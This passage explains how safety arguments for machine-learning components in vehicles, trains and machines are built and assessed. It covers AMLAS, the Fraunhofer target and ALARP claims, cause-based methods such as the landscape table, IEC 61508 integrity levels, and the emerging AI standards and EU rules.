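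A model that passes may still perform worse in the car. The detector's developers use the software library TensorFlow, while the car's small computer needs TensorFlow Lite, which stores the model's parameters less precisely. The team therefore repeats the verification on the car's hardware in stage 6. It also logs the assumptions behind the earlier stages, such as the type of sensor and the expected inputs, and plans how to detect violations of them during operation. Monitoring in the car checks whether the component still meets its requirements, and a separate review checks whether these are still the right requirements, since changes in the environment or the organisation can create new hazards.

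The method is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error, with the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision.

### Putting the hazard analysis into the argument

AMLAS assumes that the system's engineers have found the right safety requirements. In Britain, for example, school crossing patrols hold up stop signs. If nobody thought of these signs during the hazard analysis, the requirements might cover only fixed signs, and a team could complete all six stages with a detector that doesn't detect the patrols' signs.

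Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at Adelard, wrote a set of templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, that require the writer to argue for this starting point. One template covers the hazard analysis, with claims that the criteria for judging risk are adequate, that the process and the analysts are suitable, and that the analysis has identified all relevant scenarios and all potential controls. Another covers the requirements. A writer who replaces the claim "the system has property P" with "the system meets requirements R" must also claim that this replacement is justified, and support that claim by showing that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

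The argument addresses the learned component below these claims. In the template for a learned sensor, confidence in the sensor comes from real and simulated trials and from how the developers built it. Another template adds a safety monitor with guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The last template covers changes to the system over time.

Bloomfield and colleagues also have authors record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a film of the detector ignoring a crossing patrol. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, for example because the trials took place during the school holidays. Authors then add claims or evidence to address each defeater. The templates are therefore less like a form to fill in than AMLAS, and Bloomfield and colleagues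 describe them as scaffolding for the user's own reasoning.

### The case for starting from requirements

The same error can be harmless in one system and deadly in another. If a detector misses one frame for each of 180 stop signs, no harm results. If it misses all 180 frames of the same sign, the car drives across the junction, even though the failure rate per frame is identical. The Fraunhofer group can avoid this problem by counting encounters instead of frames, but somebody must first work out from the car's design that encounters are the right unit to count. Stages 1 and 2 of AMLAS consist of this work. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a cancer screening system whose safety requirements depend on how closely an independent clinician checks its output.

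A second advantage is that every artefact links to a hazard. The synthetic rain images exist because of DR5, which comes from MLR2, which comes from SR1, which exists because a car might enter a junction at speed. An auditor can follow these links to learn why the team made the images. If the manufacturer later changes the camera, the team can follow the links from DR1 and the log of assumptions to the claims it must recheck. The team could not identify those claims from an overall failure rate measured with the old camera.

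The method also requires little unfamiliar work from engineers. Safety engineers already derive requirements for components from a hazard analysis, and data scientists already split their data and compare candidate models. *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, offers a prototype tool that assembles the safety case as the team adds its artefacts.

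### What "sufficient" means

From stage 3 onwards, every AMLAS pattern contains a claim that something is sufficient. In their article for KAN, Adler and Kläs object that AMLAS does not define what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system. The Fraunhofer group had earlier made two related criticisms of arguments from requirements. It is hard to show that nothing was lost in translating safety requirements into ML requirements, and it is hard to explain why a particular measured value, such as a level of neuron coverage, is enough. The mismatch between MLR1 and SR1 is an example of both problems.

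York's published guidance places the definition of sufficient safety at the system level. Hawkins and colleagues treat acceptable risk targets as an input to AMLAS and want the system safety requirements to state the criteria for accepting risk. These criteria can come from an existing system, from standards, or from experts and users who know the context. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the system level. York has since placed AMLAS, SACE and a method for ethical questions under a single argument for the whole system, called BIG (Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*).

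This is a fair answer about the target. The Fraunhofer group doesn't derive its target inside the argument about the model either, and comparison with an existing system is close to its own GAMAB and positive risk balance. The approaches differ more in how they treat the evidence that the target is met. Kläs and colleagues point out that an AMLAS user has to justify and document any gap between the data and the data requirements, but does not calculate how the gap affects the measured performance. This omission matters for a target as strict as the Fraunhofer group's 0.002, because one wrong label in 1,000 would use up half of it, but it hardly matters for SR1, where the same label errors are a fiftieth of the permitted 5%.

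AMLAS also has no counterpart to the ALARP claim. Engineers could apply ALARP when they set the requirements. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) presents a template for systems with learned parts that also calls for well-defined, complete and valid requirements, and it names ALARP as one possible test of validity. But engineers know least about what a model can achieve when they are setting its requirements. If they settle on 95% and the first model reaches 97%, no claim in the AMLAS patterns requires them to find out whether they could have reached 99% with little extra effort.

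The data pattern is difficult to argue because data are sufficient only if they make a satisfactory model possible. The only convincing proof is a satisfactory model trained on them. If a model fails, the data may still be sufficient, since another model might have succeeded with them. A set of 20,000 images might be enough for a network that has already learned from a truck's camera but far too small for one trained from scratch. The choice of model also depends on the data, because a large network may memorise a small set. An auditor therefore can't approve the data first and the model afterwards as separate questions.

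Hawkins and colleagues accept that the stages depend on each other, so if the model fails verification, the team returns to the data, the training or even the requirements, and tries again. This works if verification can reliably detect a bad model, because the verdict then doesn't depend on which stages the team holds responsible for a failure. It works less well for rare conditions. If the testers had 100,000 images spread evenly over the 1,728 combinations in MLR2, each combination would have about 58. Even a perfect score on 58 independent images would not quite show, with 95% confidence, that the detector finds at least 95% of signs in that combination. The auditor would then have to rely more on the claims about data and training, which lack a clear standard. Paterson and colleagues themselves list two related open questions, which are how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements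 and how to justify the desired qualities of data on safety grounds.

### LOPAAS and a combined structure

York and Fraunhofer IESE worked with another Fraunhofer institute, IKS, on a project called LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems). Adler and Klaes wrote in 2022 that one of its goals was to agree on how the York and IESE approaches relate and to integrate them. The project's broader problem, according to a press release on the German science news service idw, was to make autonomous vehicles safe without making them so slow that people reject them.

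LOPAAS ended in June 2024 after three years. Fraunhofer IESE's *Groundbreaking safety standards for autonomous systems* (2024) reports a reference safety architecture, work on assessing risk and uncertainty while driving, and contributions to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and DIN SPEC 92005. It mentions safety cases for machine learning but no merged argument structure. The pyAC paper by Jöckel and colleagues, which LOPAAS partly funded, had authors from both Fraunhofer IESE and York but left the connection to AMLAS for future work. Paterson and colleagues do not discuss the two-claim structure in their 2025 review of related work.

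In 2022, Adler and Klaes were still evaluating how far their structure could count as an instance of AMLAS. Judging by the published patterns, the target claim can count as one, but the ALARP claim cannot.

A team could write the Fraunhofer stop-sign target into stage 1 of AMLAS as a requirement on the component. The calculation by Kläs and colleagues converts that requirement into a limit for the model, so in stage 2 it would serve as evidence that the limit follows from the requirement. The test results would go into stage 5, and the evidence about use outside the specified conditions into stage 6. The AMLAS verification set contains extra difficult cases, so the testers would need a second set representative of real traffic.

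The ALARP claim doesn't fit because every AMLAS requirement describes how the component must behave, while ALARP also depends on what else the developers could have done. Two teams might build detectors that give the same answer to every image and so satisfy the same requirements. If one team could have halved its detector's errors for €10,000 and the other had no such option, only the second team's detector is as safe as reasonably practicable.

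The stage 4 development log contains much of the evidence for an ALARP claim, since it records what the developers tried and how much it helped. In AMLAS, however, the log supports the claim that the model meets its requirements, while the Fraunhofer group holds that the way a model is built provides no evidence that it meets its target. A team that wants both claims would have to add an ALARP claim beside the scoping claim and link the log to it. This would clarify what "sufficient" means in the data and learning patterns. An auditor could ask whether spending more on either the data or the model would still reduce failures enough to justify the cost, instead of judging the two separately.

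## Arguing instead from the causes of failure

AMLAS requires sufficient data and sufficient training, but it does not list what tends to go wrong with either. Several groups in German industry and research instead list the known ways in which learned models go wrong, and argue that a model is safe because its developers have dealt with each one. This makes the argument much more concrete, but its conclusion depends on the list being complete.

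### Three gaps between intention and behaviour

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018), in *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving*, worked out an early example at Bosch for a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. They focused on hazards that arise without anything in the car breaking. In cold fog, for instance, the camera images blur and the radar ices over, so the car may fail to brake. They call such a deviation from the intended behaviour a functional insufficiency. Driving a set distance without an accident is weak evidence that a car has no functional insufficiencies, because the route may not include the conditions that expose them.

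Their top claim is that the detector does what its makers intend. They support it by arguing that the developers have reduced the risk from three causes, which an invented case of wheelchair users can illustrate:

- Underspecification: the intended function is more diverse than the specification. The engineers describe people who walk and forget people in wheelchairs.
- Semantic gap: the engineers rely on knowledge that they have neither documented nor justified. The specification just says "pedestrians", everyone assumes this includes wheelchair users, and the labellers leave them out.
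- Deductive gap: an invalid assumption enters between one level of the design and the next, so that the model learns the wrong features. The labels are correct, but the network has learned to look for a pair of legs.

Each cause has several sub-goals with suggested evidence. The team addresses underspecification by extending the hazard analysis to find conditions such as low sun, fog and reflective surfaces. It addresses the deductive gap by documenting what it did to stop the network from memorising its training images, and by using visualisation to see which pixels led to a detection. Gauerhof (2024) reprints and builds on this argument in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*.

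Burton, the third author, has since attributed such gaps to complexity. A street contains so many kinds of people, objects and weather, and changes so much over the years, that nobody can write down everything the detector should do, which leaves insufficiencies in the specification. The task also requires a model with a huge number of parameters that no engineer sets directly, so the model may have performance insufficiencies, meaning that it does not do what the specification requires. Both kinds of insufficiency cause doubt about the safety argument, because an auditor cannot be sure that the tests covered the right conditions or that the results will hold in operation.

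The last step explains why some omissions are hard to notice. If the engineers forget wheelchair users in the specification, the testers probably won't collect images of them either, and the detector passes its tests.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) also names the environment and the model's parameters as the two main sources of the semantic gap, but defines the term more broadly, as any discrepancy between the intended and the specified function. Under this definition, omitting wheelchair users from the specification also creates a semantic gap.

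### From gaps to safety concerns

*Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe et al., 2020) looks for causes of failure in the network itself and names four insufficiencies: its black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. A pedestrian detector with incorrect logic might rely on zebra crossings because most pedestrians in its training images stand on one. An unstable detector might stop detecting a person when a few pixels change. The black-box nature causes no accident on its own, but it makes the other three insufficiencies harder to find.

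Schwalbe and colleagues argue that developers need diverse evidence to show that the risk from these insufficiencies is low enough. For example, the detector that looks for zebra crossings could do very well in a test if most pedestrians in the test images stand on a crossing, so somebody also has to examine which parts of the image it uses.

Other researchers call such causes safety concerns. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) uses them to structure the safety work on a whole perception system. The concept fits well with ISO 21448, the car standard for hazards that arise without a fault. Schnitzer and colleagues turned the concept into a procedure for building an assurance case.

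### The landscape method, step by step

In the landscape method, a team of safety engineers, AI specialists and experts on the application goes through four steps:

1. List the concerns. The team starts from published lists and drops what does not apply. "Problems with synthetic data", for example, is irrelevant if the project uses none.
2. Break each concern down into goals for this application. Nobody can measure robustness in general, but a team can measure robustness against heavy rain.
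3. Derive verifiable requirements, each of which is either true or false. Most compare a measurement with a threshold. Where no number will do, as with a poor choice of model, the requirement can be that a set number of independent experts have approved the reasons for the choice.
4. Measure. If the result violates a requirement, the team applies a mitigation measure and measures again until the requirement is true.

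The team records everything in one table, with columns for the concern, the lifecycle stage, the requirement, the measure and the system component. An engineer responsible for data collection can filter the table by that stage and see what is left to do.

Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate the method on a driverless regional train, the subject of a German research project called safe.trAIn. One of its components is a track detector, which decides for every pixel of a camera image whether it belongs to the track. To score an image, let *A* be the set of pixels that the detector marks and *B* the set that the label marks. The score is their intersection over union (IoU),

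|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the sets do not overlap. The table shows some of the resulting entries.

| Concern | Goal | Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | The labelling process is sound | Labellers know the guideline | Knowledge test |
| Inaccurate labels | The team has checked the labels | A person has reviewed more than *x*% of them | Manual inspection of a sample |
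| Inaccurate labels | The effect of label errors is known | Damaged labels change the mean IoU by at most a set amount | Sensitivity analysis |
| Synthetic data | The detector performs similarly on real and synthetic images | The mean IoU differs by at most a set amount | Comparison on both sets |
| Synthetic data | The network processes both kinds similarly | Its neurons' activations differ by at most a set amount | Comparison of activations |
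| Lack of robustness | The detector copes with known conditions | The mean IoU reaches a set value in each | Tests on altered images |
| Lack of robustness | There are no unknown weaknesses | The mean IoU reaches a set value on newly found hard cases | Search for such cases |

Annotators need a labelling guideline because one might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed. Networks often learn well despite random label errors, but systematic errors can make them learn a wrong pattern. To measure the effect of label errors, the team trains one copy of the model on accurate labels and another on deliberately damaged ones, then compares both on accurately labelled test images. The result applies to the real model only if that model is trained with the same setup.

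Schnitzer and colleagues require more than similar scores on synthetic and real images, because that comparison depends heavily on which real images the team happens to have. They also compare how strongly the neurons respond to each kind of image. If the response patterns differ too much, the synthetic images are suspect even when the scores agree.

The work on robustness covers sensor noise, lighting, dirt or drops on the lens, weather, partly hidden tracks and geometric distortion. The team excludes deliberate attacks on the detector by argument alone, because they are very unlikely according to the train's risk analysis, a claim that readers can challenge if they disagree.

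### Requirements without numbers

The example uses letters instead of numbers for all its thresholds. Schnitzer and colleagues hold that no general rule can supply the values, so the experts on each project must choose them. They name this as a subject for future research. The argument from Bosch also requires fewer than *W*₂ missed pedestrians per 1,000 frames without giving a value for *W*₂. In her dissertation, Gauerhof still describes acceptance criteria for single components as a challenge.

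Some of the requirements would be weak even with well-chosen numbers. A report that reviewers have checked *x*% of the labels satisfies the requirement on manual inspection. If *x* is 20 and the reviewers find and correct errors in a tenth of the labels they check, the requirement is met, but about 8% of all labels are still wrong.

A detector can also have a high mean IoU and still fail dangerously. If it scores 0.95 on 990 images and 0 on the other ten, its mean is about 0.94. It would pass a threshold of 0.90 although it misses the track completely in one image out of 100. The two requirements that limit a difference do not rule this out, because a detector that is equally bad on real and synthetic images satisfies them.

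Schnitzer and colleagues do not claim that these particular metrics are sufficient. They also state that dealing with all the concerns gives no estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm, and they present their method as one part of a larger assurance case. Used alone, the method does not support the conclusion that the system is "sufficiently safe", even if every row of the table is true.

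### Modelling the environment causally

A list of causes treats each one separately, but causes such as fog, darkness and speed affect each other. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that engineers build an explicit causal model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The model covers the environment, the context and the system's internal state. It combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies in a form that a computer can check. Engineers would use it to analyse hazards, derive requirements and monitor the system in operation. The examples in this proposal from York are from autonomous driving.

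*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why an ordinary predictive model isn't enough. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor. But a safety engineer needs to know how the risk would change if visibility got worse, a sensor degraded or the operator changed the rules, and a correlation in past records may not show that.

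An invented example shows the difference. A pedestrian detector in fog misses 0.2% of people by day and 1% at night. The operator keeps most of its cars in the depot on foggy nights, so 95% of the recorded encounters in fog took place by day. The records therefore show a miss rate in fog of

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.24%.

If the operator drops the rule and 40% of the encounters in fog now happen at night, the rate becomes

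0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 1% = 0.52%.

Anyone who used the overall rate to estimate the risk in fog would underestimate it by more than half. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and chance. The engineer can change the function that represents the operator's rule, leave the others as they are, and calculate the new rate before any car goes out.

Zou and colleagues describe their models as a way to close the semantic gap in safety requirements. That is a lot to expect of a causal model, which contains only the variables that somebody thought of. But unlike a list, a causal model turns some omissions into claims that data can refute. For example, if the model has no path from the season to the detector's errors, but more errors are recorded in autumn, then the model is missing something.

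### The case for starting from causes

The best reason to start from causes is that engineers learn what to do next. A team asked to show that its data are "sufficient" may not know where to begin. In the landscape method, it writes a labelling guideline, tests its labellers, reviews a sample and measures how much label errors matter. Schnitzer and colleagues make this comparison, noting that AMLAS stays generic because it assumes no particular shortcomings of AI. A list of causes also carries experience from one project to the next, so a train maker can learn about label errors from a carmaker's experience.

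Random testing is also a slow way to find rare problems. If a condition appears in one image out of 100,000, a random test set of 10,000 images has about a 10% chance of containing it. Engineers who know about the condition can stage it or alter existing images to include it, then test the model on a thousand examples.

Knowing the cause also makes a failure easier to fix. Gauerhof ran a pedestrian detector on a public set of street videos and collected the sequences in which it overlooked people or reported people who were not there. She then looked for features these sequences shared and found ten categories of error linked to known conditions. A recurring error of this kind suggests a weakness in the training data that developers can correct, whereas they could not tell from an overall failure rate which images to add.

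### Can anyone show that the list is complete?

The Fraunhofer group objects that any list of causes is most likely incomplete, and that dealing with every item on an incomplete list does not show that a model is safe. Researchers who use such lists mostly agree with the first point. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton note that their list may need to be extended for each task. Schnitzer and colleagues concede that a team can't easily show it has found all the relevant operating conditions, so their robustness goals include a search for unknown weaknesses. They add that any assurance case that breaks a claim into smaller ones may leave out part of the original claim.

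The Fraunhofer group divides its own argument by lifecycle phases to avoid this problem. Its five phases cover every activity, but the top-level claim is about failures, and a team can carry them all out without finding every cause of failure.

Suppose the train runs on a line where fallen leaves cover the rails for two weeks each autumn. The specification lists rain, snow and fog, but not leaves. The team collects its images between March and September, trains and analyses the model, tests it on new images from the same months, and monitors image brightness in operation. Each phase has its measures and evidence, but the detector fails to find the leaf-covered track in October.

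The group had noticed this difficulty in earlier work that sorts quality measures by phase. It pointed out that someone using that approach must still show that the measures in a phase meet all the requirements for that phase, and that the list of requirements is complete. The group's own structure has the same problem, because each phase now needs its own list of causes.

A division by causes can be as complete as one by phases if it is coarse enough. If a model runs correctly on working hardware and still gives a wrong answer, either the specification differs from what people intended or the model differs from the specification. The leaves clearly fall under the first heading, but that heading would not have made anyone think of them. With either division, completeness is easy to show at the top of the tree but very hard to show at the bottom, where somebody has to name specific conditions.

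### What each division can prove

The missing item affects the two Fraunhofer claims differently. The target claim does not need a list of causes, because a test counts every failure, whatever its cause. If the testers had drawn their images from the whole year, about 4% would have shown the track under leaves, and the resulting failures would have been counted even if nobody had expected them. Representative sampling therefore protects the target claim against unknown causes, and the division into phases only ensures that somebody is responsible for the sampling. This protection covers only the conditions that were sampled, so the test misses failures from a cause that first arises later.

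The claim that failure probabilities are as low as reasonably practicable depends on causes, because developers cannot deliberately reduce a problem they have not found. But it requires only a reasonable search for causes, not a complete list of them. In each phase, an auditor could ask how the team looked for new causes and what it found in its latest search. The claim fails for the train, because one conversation with a driver who knows the line would probably have been enough to learn about the leaves.

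The two divisions fit together easily, since the landscape table already has a column for the lifecycle stage. A team could use the phases to assign responsibility and the concerns to decide what work each phase must include. Most rows would support the ALARP claim if the team changed its rule for when to stop. The landscape method lets the team stop once a requirement is met, but under ALARP it would have to continue as long as a further improvement was worth its cost.

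A team can derive some of the missing thresholds from the target claim. For example, if it reserves half of the stop-sign target of 0.002 for label errors, it could replace "reviewers have checked *x*% of the labels" with "at most one label in 1,000 is wrong". To show this with 0.9999 confidence, reviewers would have to check about 9,200 randomly chosen test-set labels and find no errors. Thresholds for neuron activations are harder to derive, because nobody knows how a difference in activations translates into missed signs.

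Test failures can also indicate how much the list of causes leaves out. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, found a way to estimate how likely the next animal in a survey is to belong to a species that nobody has recorded yet. Applied to failures, let *n* be the number of failures in a representative test and *n*₁ the number of causes that account for exactly one of them. The probability that the next failure has a new cause is then roughly

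*n*₁ / *n*.

If the testers sort 200 missed stop signs by cause and 12 causes occur only once, about 6% of future misses will come from causes that are not on the list. If the model misses a sign with probability 0.002, it will miss about one sign in 8,000 from an unlisted cause. The estimate depends on how finely the testers sort. If they put everything from drizzle to blizzards under "bad weather", few causes will occur only once and the list will look more complete than it is.

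A monitor is the remaining defence against causes that no test has revealed. Gauerhof helped to develop FACER, a small second network that checks the main network's intermediate results and flags inputs that produce inconsistent patterns. In tests on small photographs, it also recognised kinds of image noise absent from its training. This suggests that FACER might catch a camera fault that nobody has listed, but it does not show that FACER would flag leaves on a railway line. Kläs and colleagues leave detectors of unfamiliar conditions out of their sum for the same reason.

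## Fixed lists of measures, standards and law

In every structure described so far, developers build an argument and an auditor judges it. With functional safety standards, a committee of experts has traditionally decided which measures suit each level of risk, and a company complies by carrying out those measures. Some engineers want standards to do the same for learned models, so that compliance would show that a model is safe.

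### The case for lists

Fixed lists are attractive mainly because every assessor gets the same answer. If a standard required two people to label each test image independently, for example, any assessor could check the labelling records to see whether this was done. The verdict on an assurance case depends on whether the assessor finds the argument convincing, and competent assessors may disagree.

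Adler and Klaes favour assurance cases but concede that a checklist takes less reasoning and can therefore be faster and cheaper. When they discussed their proposal with companies, accident insurers and standardisation bodies, one concern was that very few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to write or audit an assurance case for a learned safety function. Assurance cases require such people at every manufacturer and every auditor, whereas a committee writing a checklist has to bring them together only once.

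Another concern was trade secrets. In an assurance case for a whole robot, the supplier, the manufacturer and the operator have to connect their arguments. The supplier can hide the details of its own part, but then nobody else can check them for mistakes. With a fixed list of measures, the supplier only has to show that it took them.

There is also little evidence that assurance cases work better. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) support them in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, but accept that the empirical evidence for their value is weak. They add that the same is true of many software engineering methods, because experiments on them are laborious and expensive.

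### How IEC 61508 gets from risk to measures

To set a function's safety integrity level (SIL), engineers can estimate the risk with categories, such as the severity of the injury and how often people are exposed to the hazard, or they can use numbers. Suppose that a chemical reactor overheats once in 20 years and would explode without an automatic shutdown. If one explosion in 10,000 years is tolerable, the shutdown may fail with a probability of at most

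(1/10,000) / (1/20) = 0.002

per demand, which is in the range for SIL 2.

The engineers then look up the measures for that SIL. The standard has tables for each step of software development, which rate techniques from "not recommended" to "highly recommended". For example, tests that execute every statement are highly recommended from SIL 2 upwards, and tests that take every branch are highly recommended from SIL 3 upwards. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique have to justify the omission. The tables also offer alternatives, so two companies can reach the same SIL with different combinations of measures.

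Some of these techniques achieve little with a learned model. For example, a typical neural network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so testing it on a single image can execute nearly every statement of its code.

### Two objections to new tables

A committee could write new tables for learned models, with steps such as data collection and training, and again grade the measures by SIL. Adler and Klaes reasonably argue that the SIL 3 measures for a learned model should be as effective as the SIL 3 measures for programmed software. But they object that IEC 61508 does not state how effective the existing measures are. It has no metric for effectiveness, and it applies the failure probabilities attached to each SIL only to random hardware faults. A committee could require reviewers to check 5% of the labels at SIL 1 and 50% at SIL 3, but could not show that checking 50% of the labels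 is as good as testing every branch of a program.

The best reason to trust the original tables is that engineers have relied on them for decades. That record concerns programmed software, so the new tables would have no such record, even if, as a defender of lists might reply, nobody measured the effect of the original tables either.

The committee could instead apply the failure probabilities for each SIL to the learned model. Adler and Klaes object that models could hardly meet them. SIL 4 allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. They put the error rate of models for common classification tasks between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have taken many of the usual measures. The best of these models would be on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 and would fail ten times too often for SIL 4.

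Those error rates date from 2022, and learned models have improved greatly since then, so this objection may weaken. The traffic-sign model of Groß and colleagues and the waste-sorting model that ONR described are still far from SIL 4, but neither is the best that current methods can achieve.

For most machines, comparing failures per demand is also too generous, because the standard uses failures per hour for functions that act often. If workers enter a robot's area ten times an hour and the detector overlooks one worker in 1,000, it fails dangerously 0.01 times per hour, which is 1,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To reach that limit, the detector could overlook only one worker in a million.

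Better models could eventually reach such figures, but a committee still would not know how much each measure on its list contributes, so it would still have trouble comparing them. A list cannot show on its own that the model is safe enough, but it can set a useful minimum, for example by requiring that test images come from different drives than training images.

### What the newer standards require

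Standards for AI in safety functions now combine lists and assurance cases in different proportions.

| Document | Scope | What it contains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any sector | Mainly measures; an assurance case is optional | Published in 2024 as guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same | Requirements on processes, methods and architectures | In preparation |
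| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Measures and an assurance argument | Published in 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly road vehicles | An assurance case and the topics it must cover | First published in 2020 |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Autonomous systems in any sector | A development process and an assurance case | Published as a German application rule |

India has adopted TR 5469 unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, developers can fill the gaps in those standards with additional methods. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. One component can contain elements of several classes. In a worker detector, for example, the arithmetic libraries can be Class I, while the trained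 network is more likely to be Class II or III. The traditional lists therefore still apply to the ordinary software inside a learned component.

TR 5469 also grades how critical the use is. A detector that decides by itself when to stop a robot arm is at the highest level, A1. If a conventional scanner makes the robot safe enough and the model only reduces the risk further, the model is at the lower level C. At levels A to C, the scheme allows only models that have finished learning before use.

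An annex to TR 5469 goes through the software tables of IEC 61508 row by row, and most of the techniques still apply. Coding rules apply to the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model. For probabilistic testing, the annex mentions defining a target probability and a test set to measure the actual probability. This is close to the Fraunhofer group's target claim.

TR 5469 describes an overall argument that the chosen methods and thresholds are compatible with a general criterion for accepting risk, such as ALARP, MEM, GAMAB or a positive risk balance, the four criteria that Kläs and colleagues discuss. It mentions an assurance case as one way to present this argument and, as a technical report, only gives guidance. The text therefore supports neither Wolny and colleagues, who write that it does not consider assurance cases, nor Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), who write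 in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that it makes an assurance argument mandatory.

Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as covering processes, methods, techniques and architectures, for use with functional safety standards. Part 3 will give examples. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

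The car industry relies more on assurance cases. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* summarises ISO/PAS 8800, which covers requirements, data, architecture and testing, as well as the evidence for an assurance argument. UL 4600 focuses on whether a company's safety case is reasonably complete and well formed, and the case can include the company's compliance with other standards. VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is broader, and is the only standard Wolny and colleagues know of that covers all safety aspects of AI and autonomous systems in every sector.

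Wolny and colleagues note that these documents list the topics to address and the mistakes to avoid, but an assessor may still reject an argument that follows them.

### How a standard could use assurance cases

Adler and Klaes suspect that a standard would be too generic if it only required an assurance case and left the contents to the case's author. A standard could also include rules for assessing the case, as the Zenzic safety case framework does, but they point out that this framework does not define when to accept a case.

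A standard or law could also fix the claims at the top of the argument. In their article for KAN, Adler and Kläs recommend that regulators concentrate on the claims essential for safety, which are usually near the top. Rules about details lower down may force manufacturers to do expensive work that is not part of a valid argument for their product. If a standard adopted the two Fraunhofer claims, for instance, the robot's manufacturer would have to support both but could choose how. In 2022, Adler and Kläs were still examining whether the two claims could serve as general criteria for assessors.

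Finally, a standard could keep its list and require an assurance case on top of it. The results of the listed measures would become evidence, and the case's author would have to explain why that evidence shows the particular product is safe. This explanation can reveal the committee's unstated assumptions. Adler and Klaes give the example of ISO 26262, which does not sufficiently cover car functions that depend on a detailed understanding of the traffic situation. The car industry therefore developed ISO 21448, which itself notes that higher levels of automation may need additional measures.

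Combining a fixed list of measures with an argument that the list fits the product currently suits learned components best. Assessors can check the routine parts quickly and uniformly, while the scarce experts focus on whether the list fits. The combination saves less effort than a list alone, because someone still has to write and judge the argument.

### The two claims in EU law

EU product laws set general requirements and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. Manufacturers do not have to use these standards, but if they do, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements that the standards cover.

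For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act contains counterparts to both Fraunhofer claims. Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". This requirement resembles the claim that failure probabilities are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but it does not mention cost. Read literally, it would require the developers of the gesture model to build the ensemble, even though they could reject it under ALARP because of its cost.

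Other parts of the Act correspond to the target claim. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, and that providers test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". The Act gives no numbers for these, so a provider still has to derive a target failure probability for its own application.

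The Act requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. It does not require an assurance case, but one could form part of this documentation.

Some of the EU AI Act's requirements concern the kind of detail that Adler and Kläs would leave to the manufacturer. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be "sufficiently representative". An assessor who read this strictly could object to the extra examples of rare gestures and badly lit scenes that the Fraunhofer group allows in training data, even if those examples make the robot safer.

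These articles no longer apply directly to machinery because of an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this law makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI safety functions in machines, so that manufacturers do not need two separate assessments. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act and give a consistent level of protection. Both claims should therefore be needed again in some form, but the exact wording is not yet known.

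The main dates are as follows:

- 20 January 2027: the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive.
- 2 December 2027: the AI Act's requirements start to apply to high-risk uses that the Act lists itself, in its Annex III.
- 2 August 2028: they start to apply to AI in other regulated products. The new AI requirements for machinery must apply by the same date.

The last two dates are later than those the AI Act originally set, partly because the necessary standards were late. For machinery, the delay leaves about 18 months in which the general safety requirements apply but the AI-specific ones may not. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, criticise this gap with the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.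 Manufacturers may use harmonised standards for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

### When a learned safety component needs outside assessment

Under the Machinery Regulation, a notified body (an independent organisation approved by a national authority) must assess certain products before sale. The European Parliament lists six categories of these products. Two of them concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components, and the other covers machines with built-in systems that perform these functions, if the systems have not been sold separately.

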